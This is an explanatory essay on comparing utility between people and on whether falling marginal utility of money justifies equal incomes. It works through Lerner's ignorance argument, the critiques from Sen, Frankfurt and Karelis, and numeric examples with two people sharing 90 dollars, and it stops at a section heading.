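# Whether an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone, and how utility is compared between people

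## What it means to compare one person's gain with another's

An interpersonal comparison of utility is a judgement about how one person's well-being, or gain in well-being, compares with another's. Economists and moral philosophers need such comparisons whenever a good is scarce and more than one person could use it. If Ana and Ben both want the only cookie, and it should go where it does the most good, somebody has to judge which of them would gain more from eating it. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) starts with the example of deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. He points out that voters and public officials face the same sort of question when they decide who should receive government help.

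*Utility* is a number for how well off a person is, and *marginal utility* is what one more unit of a good adds to that number. If Ana's first cookie of the afternoon adds 3, her second 2 and her third 1, then the three cookies add 6 to her total utility, and the marginal utility of the third is 1. Economists call this decline *diminishing marginal utility*. It describes only Ana's utility, so we can't use it to work out how much a cookie would add to Ben's.

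What the number measures depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives three standard kinds of answer. Hedonists count the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists count satisfied preferences. Objective-list theorists count goods such as knowledge or friendship, and many of them hold that these benefit even a person who neither wants nor enjoys them. The choice of theory can change who gains more. Ben might want the cookie badly but barely enjoy it, while Ana wants it mildly but enjoys every bite. Ben would then gain more in satisfied desire, and Ana would gain more in pleasure. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a more extreme case, a drug that gives no pleasure but produces a strong craving every morning, with a free and endless supply. Simply adding up satisfied desires would count every dose as a gain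 for the addict, while adding up pleasures would not.

Economists mostly settled on preferences because choices can be observed, whereas pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to measure, especially when one person's have to be weighed against another's. This made it easier to study one person at a time, but it is much less clear whether it made comparing people easier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, comparisons are hardest to justify if welfare is a feeling that only its owner can experience. They become more tractable if welfare is the satisfaction of desires, since one could then treat everyone's most preferred outcomes as equivalent, and likewise their least preferred. But people who are used to very little may come to want very little, and would then count as doing very well. Resources are the easiest to compare, but comparing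 them leaves out what each person gets from them, which was the original question about Ana and Ben.

### Ordinal and cardinal scales

An *ordinal* scale only ranks options. If Ben prefers cake to a cookie and a cookie to nothing, the numbers 4, 2 and 0 record that ranking, and so do 900, 2 and 0. A *cardinal* scale also gives meaning to the gaps between the numbers. Harsanyi notes that most economic theory uses only ordinal utility. It isn't obvious at first what behaviour could reveal the size of a gap.

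John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found an answer in choices between gambles. Offer Ben a cookie for certain, or a coin toss between cake and nothing. If he is indifferent, then on a scale of their kind

U(cookie) = ½ U(cake) + ½ U(nothing),

which rearranges to

U(cookie) − U(nothing) = U(cake) − U(cookie).

For Ben, the step in utility from nothing to a cookie is as large as the step from a cookie to cake, so 0, 2, 4 fits his preferences but 0, 2, 900 does not. If he strictly preferred the sure cookie, the step from nothing to a cookie would be larger.

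Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls objected that numbers obtained this way merely reflect an attitude to gambling, which has no moral significance. Harsanyi rejected the objection, but it has some force. A person who hates uncertainty will take the sure cookie, and the scale will then show falling marginal utility however much they would have enjoyed the cake.

### Ben's scale, multiplied by ten

A cardinal utility scale doesn't fix where zero sits or how big one unit is. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in both respects but describe the same temperatures, and we can compare their readings because we know how to convert between them. Nobody knows how to convert between Ana's utility scale and Ben's.

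Suppose the cookie is worth 3 on Ana's scale and 2 on Ben's. Anyone who adds up gains will give it to Ana. Now multiply every number on Ben's scale by ten, so that getting nothing is worth 0, a cookie 20 and cake 40. Ben still ranks the three in the same order, and he is still indifferent between the sure cookie and the coin toss, since half of 40 is 20. Both scales fit every choice he could make, whether among sure things or gambles. But 20 is more than Ana's 3, so the cookie now goes to Ben. Nobody's tastes have changed, so who gets the cookie depends on an arbitrary choice of scale for Ben.

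In 1957, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote that "we do not seem to have any 'outside thing'" that two people could both measure to find the relation between their units of utility. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) uses the line as its epigraph.

### Levels and units

So far the question has been who gains more, which calls for a *unit comparison*: Ana's change in utility against Ben's change. A *level comparison* asks instead which of them is better off. Harsanyi observes that everyday comparisons are mostly of gains, as with the concert ticket. Moral theories divide on the matter. Utilitarians, who rank outcomes by the sum of everyone's utility, need unit comparisons and have no use for levels. The maximin rule, associated with Rawls, ranks outcomes by how well off the worst-off person is, and it needs levels and has no use for units. (Rawls later identified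 the worst off by their share of "primary goods", such as income and liberties, and dropped utility for this purpose.)

To illustrate the difference, suppose Ana's level is 1 without the cookie and 4 with it, and Ben's is 9 without it and 11 with it. Their gains are still 3 and 2.

| Change to the numbers | Ana, without / with | Ben, without / with | Who gets the cookie for the largest total | Who gets it under maximin |
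|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 / 4 | 9 / 11 | Ana | Ana |
| Multiply Ben's by ten | 1 / 4 | 90 / 110 | Ben | Ana |
| Subtract ten from Ben's | 1 / 4 | −1 / 1 | Ana | Ben |
| Square both people's | 1 / 16 | 81 / 121 | Ben | Ana |

Subtracting ten from all of Ben's numbers leaves his gain at 2, so the sum still favours Ana. But it also puts Ben below her, so maximin now favours him. Squaring everyone's numbers leaves every judgement about who is better off unchanged, so maximin still favours Ana, but it distorts the gains enough that the sum now favours Ben. Multiplying Ben's numbers alone can change the result under either rule. In this example, maximin still favours Ana only because Ben starts so far ahead of her.

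Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, state formally what information a rule for ranking lists of people's utilities may use. They specify which changes to the numbers preserve all the real information, then require the rule to give the same ranking after any of those changes. This requirement is very restrictive if each person's scale may be stretched and shifted separately. A rule that can also rank any two lists, prefers a list in which everyone is better off, and does not change abruptly when the numbers change slightly must then follow only the utility of one fixed person. This is a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem, which he proved for ordinal utilities without comparisons between people.

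Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that cardinal utility does not solve this problem, even though it contains much more information about each person. When a rule ranks two outcomes by people's utilities alone, it uses just two numbers for each person, and a suitable stretch and shift of the scale can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order. Within a single such ranking, a cardinal scale that cannot be compared with anyone else's is therefore no better than an ordinal one. The rule needs a link between people's scales, which measuring each person's utility more finely does not provide.

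Being able to compare both levels and units of utility makes many rules possible, but a few conditions narrow them to two kinds. Blackorby and Bossert report a theorem by Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers for societies of three or more people. It covers rules that treat people impartially, approve any change that helps someone and hurts nobody, ignore people whom the choice does not affect, and do not always side with the better off of two people whose interests conflict. Any such rule either ranks outcomes by total utility (apart from ties) or uses *leximin*, which compares the worst off first and breaks ties by comparing the next worst off.

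The two pairs of distinctions also constrain each other, as Harsanyi shows. Somebody who thinks utility is only ordinal cannot accept unit comparisons. If Ana's gain from a cookie equals Ben's gain from an apple, and her gain from cake is larger than Ben's gain from that apple, then she gains more from cake than from a cookie. Her own gains are therefore comparable, which makes her scale cardinal. Conversely, somebody who accepts cardinal utility and level comparisons must also accept unit comparisons. If two of Ana's situations match two of Ben's in level, the distance between those levels gives a common unit, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the conversion between temperature scales. Harsanyi assumes that two such matches exist, but there would be none if Ana's worst prospect were better than Ben's best.

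### Three claims about a dollar

The choice of a common unit can settle in advance whether an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone. Money is an obvious candidate, since everyone uses it and dollars are easy to count. Caradonna and Raines call people's utilities comparable when some common operation, such as handing over one more unit of a good, always raises each person's utility by the same amount. In their simplest example, everybody's utility is the quantity of one good plus some function of another, and the first good supplies the unit. If that good is money, an extra dollar adds exactly one to both a pauper's utility and a millionaire's, because of how the unit was defined. They also allow operations that increase everything a person has by the same percentage. With that as the unit, equal percentage gains count equally, so an extra dollar counts for more when a person has less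 to begin with. The same preferences may allow more than one such unit, and totals calculated in different units can rank policies differently. Caradonna and Raines do not present any of these units as a measure of what people actually feel.

In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Marshall was willing to call two pleasures equal if each would induce a man to pay a shilling, provided the men had the same rank in life and the same means. He thought twopence measured more utility for a poorer man than for a richer one, and that a clerk on £100 a year would walk to work in heavier rain than a clerk on £300. The clerks illustrate his point well but are weaker evidence than they look, because their behaviour shows only that the poorer man will put up with more rain to save a fare. To conclude that the fare matters more to him, one has to assume that getting wet is about equally unpleasant for both.

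An assumption of this kind usually slips in unannounced, because people who argue about sharing money tend to run three claims together:

- Marginal utility falls: each further dollar adds less for the same person than the one before.
- Everyone has the same curve: utility depends on money in the same way for every person, so equal amounts give equal utility.
- A poorer person gains more from a dollar than a richer one.

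If two people share a utility curve and marginal utility falls as money rises, the poorer person gains more from an extra dollar. If u(m) is the utility of having m dollars, its slope, u′(m), is the marginal utility. When Ana has $20,000 and Ben has $60,000 and they share this curve, a dollar adds about u′(20,000) to Ana's utility and u′(60,000) to Ben's. The slope falls as m rises, so Ana's gain is larger. Comparing their gains only requires comparing two points on the same curve. This is why Harsanyi can write that interpersonal comparisons would pose no problem if all individuals had the same utility function. He adds that individuals don't have the same function, because they differ in their ability to draw satisfaction from given resources.

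Unless we assume that Ana and Ben have the same utility curve, we can't conclude from falling marginal utility which of them gains more from an extra dollar. If we multiply Ben's utility scale by ten, his marginal utility still falls with each dollar, but each dollar adds ten times as much utility as before.

A poorer person can gain more from an extra dollar even if people's utility curves differ. Suppose utility can be measured in a common unit, and an extra dollar adds 1/m for Ana and k/m for Ben, where m is the person's own income and k is how many times as much Ben gains from a dollar as Ana would at the same income. If Ana earns $20,000 and Ben earns $60,000, Ben gains more only if k is above 3. At k = 2, their curves differ, but Ana still gains more. Across a large population, if k varies but is unrelated to income, poorer people gain more on average, although some rich people gain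 more than some poor people. If k rises with income, poorer people's average advantage shrinks and can reverse.

Pigou anticipated most of this in *The Economics of Welfare*. His case for moving income from rich to poor begins with two men "of similar temperament", a milder form of the same-curve assumption. He concedes that the benefit of the transfer would be seriously doubtful if the rich were inherently able to get more satisfaction from any given income. He also allows that upbringing might produce a similar gap, and that a poor man who suddenly comes into money may spend it foolishly. But he argues that such differences fade because over time, and certainly over a generation, a higher income lets people develop the capacities to enjoy it. As support, he quotes a report to the Poor Law Commissioners which found that spending on drink was falling as wages rose.

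That answer covers differences produced by poverty, but not inborn differences or the case of a person whose body creates unusual expenses. A fall in spending on drink is also weak evidence of how much satisfaction anyone gets. Pigou's second argument depends less on people having similar temperaments. He thinks much of the satisfaction the rich get from a large income comes from being richer than other people, and they keep that satisfaction if all the rich lose income together.

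The case for moving a dollar from Ben to Ana requires only that Ana gains more utility from it than Ben loses. Concluding that exactly equal shares produce the largest total utility also requires assuming that both have the same utility curve, so that each would get the same utility from the same amount of money.

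## The argument from falling marginal utility to equal shares

Utilitarians give equality no weight of its own, but many have favoured equal incomes because they expected them to produce the largest total utility. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt criticised this reasoning in his essay *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987). He identified two premises in it: each person's marginal utility of money always falls, and everyone has the same utility function for money.

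Economists had stated both premises before him. Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1971 that equality of income follows from maximising total utility if individuals have the same utility function, with diminishing marginal utility. Paul Samuelson made the point about taxes in his textbook *Economics*. If each extra dollar brings a person less satisfaction, and rich and poor have the same capacity for satisfaction, then moving a dollar from a millionaire to someone on a median income should increase total utility. The same reasoning applies to each further dollar until there is no gap between the two.

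For the general proof, let n people with the same utility function u share a fixed sum Y, with person i receiving yᵢ. A small transfer from person i to person j changes total utility by about u′(yⱼ) − u′(yᵢ) for each dollar moved. When total utility is at its maximum, no transfer can raise it, so marginal utility must be the same for everyone. Because u′ always falls as income rises, two people can have the same marginal utility only if they have the same income. Everyone therefore gets Y/n.

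The argument needs the same-curve assumption only for its last step, from equal marginal utilities to equal incomes. Maximising total utility requires equal marginal utilities whether or not people share a curve. In his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*, Sen mentions an interpretation on which equalising marginal utilities already treats everyone's interests equally.

The political scientist Page (1979), in *Utilitarian Arguments for Equality*, also assumes that the population and the total income are fixed, and that utility is cardinal and comparable between people. Page points out that the same-curve assumption allows for different tastes. People can spend their money differently, some on snails and others on grits, as long as they get the same utility from the same total income.

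Some definitions of diminishing marginal utility already include a comparison between people. *Utilitarianism Is a Form of Egalitarianism* (Venkatesh 2025), a defence of the utilitarian case, defines a good as having diminishing marginal utility when an extra unit would produce more well-being for somebody who has less of it than for somebody who has more. Anyone who says that money has diminishing marginal utility in this sense has already granted that a poorer person gains more from a dollar than a richer one.

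### When the curves differ

Suppose Ana and Ben have 90 dollars to divide. Ana's utility from y dollars is ln y, the natural logarithm of y, and Ben's is 2 ln y. Assume for now that their utilities share a unit. The next dollar adds about 1/y for Ana and 2/y for Ben, so both have falling marginal utility.

At 45 dollars each, another dollar would add about 0.022 to Ana's utility and 0.044 to Ben's, so moving a dollar from Ana to Ben raises the total. If Ana gets a and Ben gets b, their marginal utilities are equal when 1/a = 2/b, or b = 2a. The best split is therefore 30 dollars for Ana and 60 for Ben. Falling marginal utility still limits the transfers, but they should now stop at this split instead of at equal shares.

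Frankfurt thought real people differ in this way, and that their utility functions for money are not even roughly alike. Some people have physical, mental or emotional conditions that limit the satisfaction they can get. Others, disability aside, enjoy things more than most people. He took it to be common knowledge that people who spend the same amount get very different amounts of utility from it. He also denied that the marginal utility of money always falls, which is a separate dispute. Weithman notes in a review of *On Inequality* that Frankfurt reissued the essay in 2015 with only slight revisions, so he evidently hadn't changed his mind.

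Frankfurt offered no measurements, and it is hard to tell from his examples how large the differences are. But the same-curve assumption is so strong that only a few exceptions would make it false. Even so, economists have often simplified policy analysis by assuming that everyone has the same preferences, as Manski (2025) observes in *What is the general Welfare?*.

Giving up the assumption that people have similar utility functions is also risky, because anyone can then claim that those who already have money benefit most from it. The nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth came close to this. Venkatesh quotes him defending the privilege "of birth, of talent and of the male sex" on the ground that different classes of people have different utility functions. Page suspects that utilitarians who argued this way had little evidence and wanted to avoid the conclusion that the rich should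 give up income. He thinks almost anyone could learn to appreciate an elegant old sherry, given time and opportunity.

### Ignorance in place of sameness

The economist Abba Lerner tried to justify equal shares without assuming that everyone has the same utility curve. In *The Economics of Control* (1944), he accepted that people differ in their capacity for satisfaction but argued that nobody can tell who has which capacity. Suppose a planner knows that one of our two people has the curve ln y and the other has 2 ln y, but doesn't know which. Lerner would treat the two possibilities as equally likely.

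| Ana's share / Ben's share | Total utility if Ben has 2 ln y | Total utility if Ana has 2 ln y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 / 45 | 11.42 | 11.42 | 11.42 |
| 42 / 48 | 11.48 | 11.35 | 11.41 |
| 30 / 60 | 11.59 | 10.90 | 11.24 |
| 20 / 70 | 11.49 | 10.24 | 10.87 |

The 30 and 60 split is the best possible if the larger share goes to the right person, but a poor one otherwise. Compared with equal shares, guessing right gains 0.17 and guessing wrong loses 0.52. Lerner himself argued this way in passages quoted by Friedman (1947) in *Lerner on the Economics of Control*. He said that a blind move away from equality is as likely to help as to hurt, but the probable loss is larger than the probable gain. In an earlier review of Lerner's book, *Mr. Lerner on "The Economics of Control"*, Meade (1945) distinguished this "interesting and elegant proof" from the familiar rule that marginal utilities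 should be equal.

Averaging the two curves also shows why Lerner's argument works. Each person has an even chance of having either curve, so the planner's expected utility from giving anyone y dollars is 1.5 ln y. This function is the same for Ana and Ben, so the original argument for equal shares applies directly. Lerner has in effect restored the same-curve assumption, but applied it to the planner's expectations rather than to people's actual utility.

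The size of the difference between the curves doesn't affect the result either. If one of them were 20 ln y, the average would be 10.5 ln y, and equal shares would still be best. So the planner doesn't need to know the conversion rate between Ana's scale and Ben's, but there must be one, because otherwise there is no total to maximise. The first requirement on Friedman's list for Lerner's proof is that it must be meaningful to call one person's satisfaction greater than another's and to add them together. Meade's remark that the proof works "although we cannot directly compare" satisfactions is right only if the comparison has an answer that we can't find out.

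It took a long time for anyone to state the theorem in a form that others accepted. Lerner rejected a proof by William Breit and William Culbertson, and they rejected his, which left what McManus, Walton and colleagues (1972), in *Distributional Equality and Aggregate Utility*, called a void that they set out to fill. The following year Sen (1973), in *On Ignorance and Equal Distribution*, published a more general version. Stewart (2021), in *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity*, restates it with four assumptions:

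- There is a fixed sum of money to distribute.
- Social welfare depends on everyone's utility. It never falls when someone's utility rises, it ignores who is who, and it is concave.
- Each person's utility is a concave function of income.
- For any given utility function, each person is equally likely to be the one who has it.

A function is *concave* if it never lies below the straight line between two of its points. For an individual's utility, this means marginal utility never rises. For social welfare, it means a more equal spread of utility counts as at least as good as a less equal one with the same total. Simple addition of utilities and rules that give extra weight to people who are badly off both meet this condition, so the theorem isn't only for utilitarians.

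The proof averages an unequal distribution over every possible reshuffling of its incomes, which gives the equal distribution. For example, the 30 and 60 split and its reverse, 60 and 30, average to 45 and 45. Because welfare is concave, welfare at the equal distribution is at least as high as the average welfare across the reshufflings. With equal probabilities, that average is the planner's expected welfare from the unequal distribution. In the table, welfare is 11.42 with equal shares, and expected welfare is 11.24 with the unequal split.

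"At least as high" allows ties. If Ana and Ben had the straight-line utilities y and 2y, every division of the 90 dollars would give an expected total of 135, and the planner would have no reason to prefer equal shares. Only strictly falling marginal utility, or a planner's aversion to unequal utility, makes equal shares the single best choice.

### Whether anything follows from ignorance

Most of the criticism targeted the assumption that each match of curves to people is equally likely. This is a definite claim rather than an admission of ignorance. Calling a coin fair is the same kind of claim, and a person who has never examined the coin isn't entitled to make it. The economist Ian Little wrote in 1950 that "from complete ignorance nothing but complete ignorance can follow", and J. de V. Graaff made the same complaint in 1957.

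Friedman had already offered a way to avoid this problem. He thought Lerner's appeal to "equal ignorance" was loose, and he replaced it with the empirical claim that, where incomes are unequal, a person's income is statistically independent of their capacity to enjoy it. If we sort a large population by capacity into classes whose members all have the same curve, independence makes the average income the same in every class. The two-premise argument applies within each class, so dividing the class's income equally maximizes its total utility. Since the class averages are the same, everyone in society ends up with the same income.

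This argument is rigorous, but it depends on a claim of fact that could be false. People who get more out of money might well work longer hours or choose better-paid jobs, and then the higher incomes would go disproportionately to them. In the 90-dollar example, incomes of 30 and 60 do better than equal shares only if the larger income goes to the person who gets more out of money slightly more than three times in four. A weak link between income and capacity could justify some inequality, but not that much.

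Sen instead dropped probabilities altogether. Under the *maximin* rule, the planner picks the distribution whose worst case is best. The worst case here is the unluckiest match of curves to people, not the worst-off person as in Rawls's rule. Equal shares guarantee 11.42, while the worst case for the 30 and 60 split is 10.90. Sen proved the general result from the first three assumptions above and two more, that anybody might have any of the utility functions and that no utility function falls without limit. The logarithm does fall without limit as income approaches zero, but Sen noted that this last condition is stronger than he needed. McManus and colleagues also had a maximin result, and concluded that "the worrisome hypothesis of equal probability is not necessary for Lerner's conclusion".

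That replaces a doubtful probability with a doubtful decision rule, maximin. In an example Stewart adapts from Luce and Raiffa, one option pays a ten-millionth of a unit in one state of the world and 10⁶⁰ units in each of ninety-nine others. The alternative pays a millionth of a unit in all hundred. Maximin picks the alternative because its worst outcome is better, and it would do so however large the first option's other prizes were. If that choice is absurd, equal shares need a better justification than maximin.

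Stewart's own approach lies between the two. A planner who has no grounds for any particular probability can use a set of probabilities instead, and a completely ignorant planner uses the set of every possible probability. Philosophers call these *imprecise probabilities*. Using them avoids Little and Graaff's objection to equal odds, but the planner can no longer give each distribution a single expected value. The planner then needs a rule for choosing among options whose expected values are ranges, and there are several candidates.

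These rules recommend different splits even in the 90-dollar example. A cautious planner who compares the lowest expected totals chooses 45 and 45. An optimist who compares the highest expected totals chooses 30 and 60, or 60 and 30, because only these splits can reach 11.59. A third rule, *E-admissibility*, permits any split that is best under at least one probability, which here includes equal shares and everything else from 30 and 60 to 60 and 30.

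Stewart proves that equal distribution is permissible under complete ignorance on five of the six rules considered, all but the optimist's rule. In general, just two of the rules make it the only permissible choice, and that result requires a stronger assumption about society's aversion to inequality. Both of these rules involve some of maximin's caution.

Calling a distribution "permissible" can be very weak support for it. Stewart imagines dividing 100 dollars between two people, one with utility y and the other with utility √y. If the planner gives one person $99.75 and the other $0.25, total utility is 100.25 if the planner guesses correctly who has which utility function, and about 10.24 otherwise. Equal shares yield about 57.07 for certain. E-admissibility permits both distributions. Stewart suggests that such cases might be a reason to doubt that a distribution is fair just because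 somebody could reasonably choose it in ignorance.

Little's slogan is still too strong. The last two rows of the table show that the 20 and 70 split is worse than 30 and 60 whether Ana or Ben has the steeper curve, so a planner can rule it out without any view about which is more likely. Knowing how much people's curves could differ, and that marginal utility falls on all of them, is enough to exclude the most extreme divisions. Reaching equality also requires either even odds or a cautious rule.

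### A planner who knows something

Real planners are rarely in complete ignorance. Suppose the planner thinks Ben has the steeper curve with probability p. Ben's expected utility from b dollars is then (1 + p) ln b and Ana's from a dollars is (2 − p) ln a, so the expected total is highest when Ben gets 30(1 + p) dollars. That is 45 dollars at p = ½ and 60 at p = 1. At p = 0.6, Ben gets 48 dollars and Ana gets 42, and the expected total is 11.427, compared with 11.420 for equal shares.

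Exactly equal shares are therefore best only when the odds of who has which curve are exactly even. But a weak hunch justifies only a small departure from equality, and the benefit is tiny. If finding out who has which curve takes any resources, or gives people a reason to lie, equal shares may well be the better policy even for a planner with a hunch.

*Generalized Probabilistic Egalitarianism* (Thistle 2007) extends the theorem to unequal probabilities and to distributions with different average incomes. Thistle finds that the less fully utilities can be measured and compared, the more the planner must know about who has which utility function.

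Friedman considered the opposite case, in which the planner knows everyone's capacity for satisfaction. He argued that Lerner's proof depends on ignorance of these capacities, so it would fail if someone discovered how to measure them. Such a discovery must be conceivable, he thought, because otherwise talk of capacities is meaningless. He imagined that a hundred people in the United States were such efficient "pleasure machines" that maximising total utility would require giving each of them ten thousand times the income of the next most efficient person. Friedman, who took the argument largely from the economist Henry Simons, asked whether Lerner would accept that distribution and expected readers to say no. He concluded that equality is the more fundamental aim and that the aim of maximising total satisfaction should be given up.

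The theorem still holds, because it applies only while planners are ignorant. But Lerner's egalitarianism depends on that ignorance, and every advance in measuring how much people get out of money would weaken his case for giving them equal amounts, unless the measurements showed that people are alike. The example is extreme, though. If utility is logarithmic in income, the incomes that maximize total utility are proportional to the multipliers, so each of the hundred would have to get ten thousand times as much utility as anyone else from a doubling of income.

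Page accepts that people's utility functions may differ, but worries that the differences are hard to measure and that rewarding sensitivity would encourage people to fake it. He therefore argues that a theory of distribution should presume that utility functions are identical unless there is strong evidence against it, and make exceptions only for compelling circumstances such as physical disabilities, where it should compensate people. This seems a sensible rule for governments, but compensating people for disabilities doesn't follow from maximising total utility. As Page points out, maximisation gives less money to someone whose disability reduces the utility they get from each dollar. He instead justifies compensation by arguing that people who didn't know who they would turn out to be might accept a lower average utility in return for protection against utter misery.

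Knowing people's needs also changes the answer. *Fair Division with Uncertain Needs and Tastes* (Tesfatsion 1985) studies a planner who knows how much each person needs to survive but not how much utility each would get from anything beyond that. If there is enough to keep everyone alive, and the planner must do so, the best rule is to meet each person's need first and then divide the rest equally. Suppose Ana needs nothing and Ben needs 20 of the 90 dollars. Seventy dollars remain, so Ana gets 35 and Ben gets 55. Their incomes differ because Lerner's reasoning is applied only to the 70 dollars left after Ben's need is met.

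Without the requirement to keep everybody alive, maximizing total utility can mean letting someone die. In Tesfatsion's model, a person who gets less than the subsistence amount dies and has zero utility, so money that only brings someone up to subsistence adds nothing to the total. In one of the paper's examples, two people share one unit of a resource. The first needs none of it to survive, and both get utility 1 − e⁻ˣ from an amount x above their need. If the second person needs more than about 0.24 of the resource, the planner maximizes total utility by giving everything to the first and letting the second die, even though there is enough to keep both alive.

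Concavity fails here because utility stays flat up to the subsistence level and then starts to rise, so marginal utility goes up at that point before it falls. Equal division can therefore do badly. If two people each need half of the resource to subsist, equal shares leave both at the threshold with zero utility, while giving all of it to either one produces a positive total. Tesfatsion recovers the result if everybody infinitely prefers life to death, or if the "need" is only a poverty line, below which extra money still does some good. Otherwise the right to subsistence has to be a separate moral principle that takes priority over maximizing total utility.

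### Other people's incomes and the size of the total

The argument so far assumes that each person's utility depends only on their own income. Lerner made this assumption explicitly, and Meade found it disconcerting that he hadn't examined it more carefully. A man who beautifies his house may please his neighbours, and one who shows off a diamond ring may make them miserable. Pigou had already used the pleasure of being richer than others to argue for taxing the rich together. Venkatesh makes a related case from modern studies, many of which find that people report higher well-being when they have more relative to those around them. If relative position matters, taking a dollar from a rich person also harms or benefits other people, so comparing two marginal utilities no longer settles whether the transfer raises total utility. Venkatesh expects these effects to favour equality on the whole,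 but that is an empirical claim that neither of Frankfurt's premises establishes.

The assumption of a fixed total causes more trouble. If everyone receives the same income whatever they do, some people will work less, and there will be less to share. Lerner conceded the need for a compromise between equality and incentives. In Sen's corrected condition, transfers should continue until the gainers' marginal gain equals the losers' marginal loss, after allowing for the transfers' effect on the total. If everyone has the same utility curve, transfers will generally stop before incomes are equal.

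The 90-dollar example shows how much money can be lost in equalising incomes before it stops being worthwhile. If Ana and Ben keep $30 and $60, a planner who can't tell their utility curves apart expects a total utility of 11.24. Equal shares of about $42.43 each, or $84.85 altogether, give the same expected total. Equalising is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the $90 by less than about $5.15. If the incomes were further apart, say $10 and $80, the break-even total would fall to about $56.57, so equalising would be worthwhile even if a third of the money were lost.

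Friedman questioned treating income as something to hand out. In a market economy, incomes largely result from how people use their skills and property, so a government can't redistribute incomes and expect production to carry on as before. He suggested that Lerner should have asked about the distribution of resources instead. Training people or taxing inheritances changes what people bring to the market, and may interfere less with production than redistributing what they earn there.

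## Whether and how fast the marginal utility of money falls

The calculations for Ana and Ben used a logarithm, the oldest formula for the utility of money. *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954), first published in Latin in 1738, describes a very poor man with a lottery ticket that has an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. On average the ticket pays 10,000. Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician, thought the poor man could sensibly sell it for 9,000, while a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. The odds are the same for both men, so the difference must come from what the money would do for them.

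His hypothesis was that a small gain adds utility in proportion to the gain, and in inverse proportion to what the person already has. For somebody with wealth x, a small gain dx adds b·dx/x, where b is a constant. Adding up such gains from a starting wealth of a gives

utility gained = b ln(x/a).

In Bernoulli's theory, every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. He counted earning power as wealth, so even a beggar has some, and only a starving man has none.

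To support the exact formula, Bernoulli compared a man living on the income from 100,000 ducats with one living on the income from 100,000 half-ducats. He thought a ducat must mean to the first man what a half-ducat means to the second, so a gain of one ducat gives the second man twice as much utility. But both men pay the same price for bread, so the argument makes it plausible that the poorer man gains more without showing that he gains exactly twice as much.

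Bernoulli knew of exceptions, which he called "exceedingly rare". For example, a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom may value that sum more than a poorer man would. Bernoulli also granted that one ducat means more to some men than many ducats do to poorer men, but he set this aside because he was concerned with one individual at different levels of wealth. In effect, he allowed b to differ from person to person. This made no difference to his theory of gambling, because b cancels out when someone compares two gambles.

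### Why each dollar might do less than the one before

Satiation is a more familiar reason to expect the marginal utility of money to fall. A third ice cream, for example, gives less pleasure than the first. Frankfurt objected that people can tire of any one good without tiring of money, because they can spend the next dollar on something else.

Lerner argued that the marginal utility of money falls because people first buy whatever gives them the most satisfaction for the price. As their income grows, they move on to things they had previously passed over, so each extra dollar buys less satisfaction than the one before.

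Frankfurt replied with an example about buttered popcorn. Suppose popcorn and butter cost $5 each, and a woman gets 1 unit of utility from plain popcorn, none from butter alone and 10 from the two together. With her first $5 she buys the popcorn, as Lerner would predict. With her next $5 she buys the butter, which adds 9 units. She has spent her money as well as possible at each step, yet the marginal utility of each $5 has risen from 1 to 9.

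The philosopher Charles Karelis found another gap in Lerner's argument. Lerner assumed that consumers spend their income so as to get the most satisfaction from it. In *Distributive Justice and the Public Good*, Karelis (1986) argued that the proof needs a stronger premise, that at every income one particular set of purchases is better than all the others. If two purchases are equally good, the second dollar can add as much satisfaction as the first.

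Saving for something expensive gives a similar result to the popcorn. If Ben wants a $1,000 sofa, the first $999 only brings him closer to buying it, and the last dollar lets him buy it. Frankfurt called this crossing a "utility threshold". Bernoulli's prisoner faces one too, since 1,999 ducats would not buy his freedom. So do the people in Tesfatsion's model, who gain nothing from money until they have enough to survive.

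### Bee stings and bus fares

Karelis thought that rising marginal utility was normal among very poor people. In his 2007 book *The Persistence of Poverty*, according to Fenio's *Book Review*, he separates "pleasers", such as ice cream, from "relievers", which remove some trouble. Putting salve on one of many bee stings hardly helps, because the others still hurt. Likewise, paying the first of ten overdue bills brings much less relief than paying the last.

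Many goods relieve a problem until people have enough of them, and give pleasure after that. BIEN, a network of people who study and promote basic income, reported a talk in which Karelis applied the idea to bus fares. Someone with a 20-mile journey to work would hardly pay to ride the first mile and walk the other 19, but might gladly pay to ride the last mile after walking 19. Once the journey is covered, further transport is worth less and less.

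Karelis concluded that very poor people can be acting rationally when they don't work, save or stay in school, since a small improvement leaves them with most of their troubles. If he is right, it is a mistake to give many people a little help each. Suppose ten people each have ten unpaid bills of $100. $1,000 could pay one bill for each person or all ten bills for one person. If marginal utility rises, paying all of one person's bills produces more total utility. Even taking money from the other nine to finish paying that person's bills would increase total utility.

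In Econlib's *The Persistence of Poverty*, the economist Bryan Caplan accepted the bee-sting example but not the general rule. Sleep is a reliever, he pointed out, yet few people would swap eight nights of seven hours' sleep for seven nights of eight hours and one night of none. Sight is also a reliever, and most people would prefer one good eye for certain to an even chance of normal vision or blindness. He also gave examples of pleasures that increase with quantity, such as hobbies that people enjoy more as they learn. So even if some goods have rising marginal utility, it's unclear why poor people would encounter them more often than rich people do.

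Caplan's best evidence is how poor people spend. If each extra dollar did more good than the last, they would go hungry on some days to eat well on others, or alternate between the street and a comfortable hotel. Instead, they mostly eat cheap meals every day and rent cheap rooms by the month. Karelis cited the ancient Lydians, who supposedly ate every other day during a famine, but one old story is weak evidence for a law about poverty. Fenio, who liked Karelis's book, also asked for evidence that its theory would hold in poorer countries.

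### What is left after averaging

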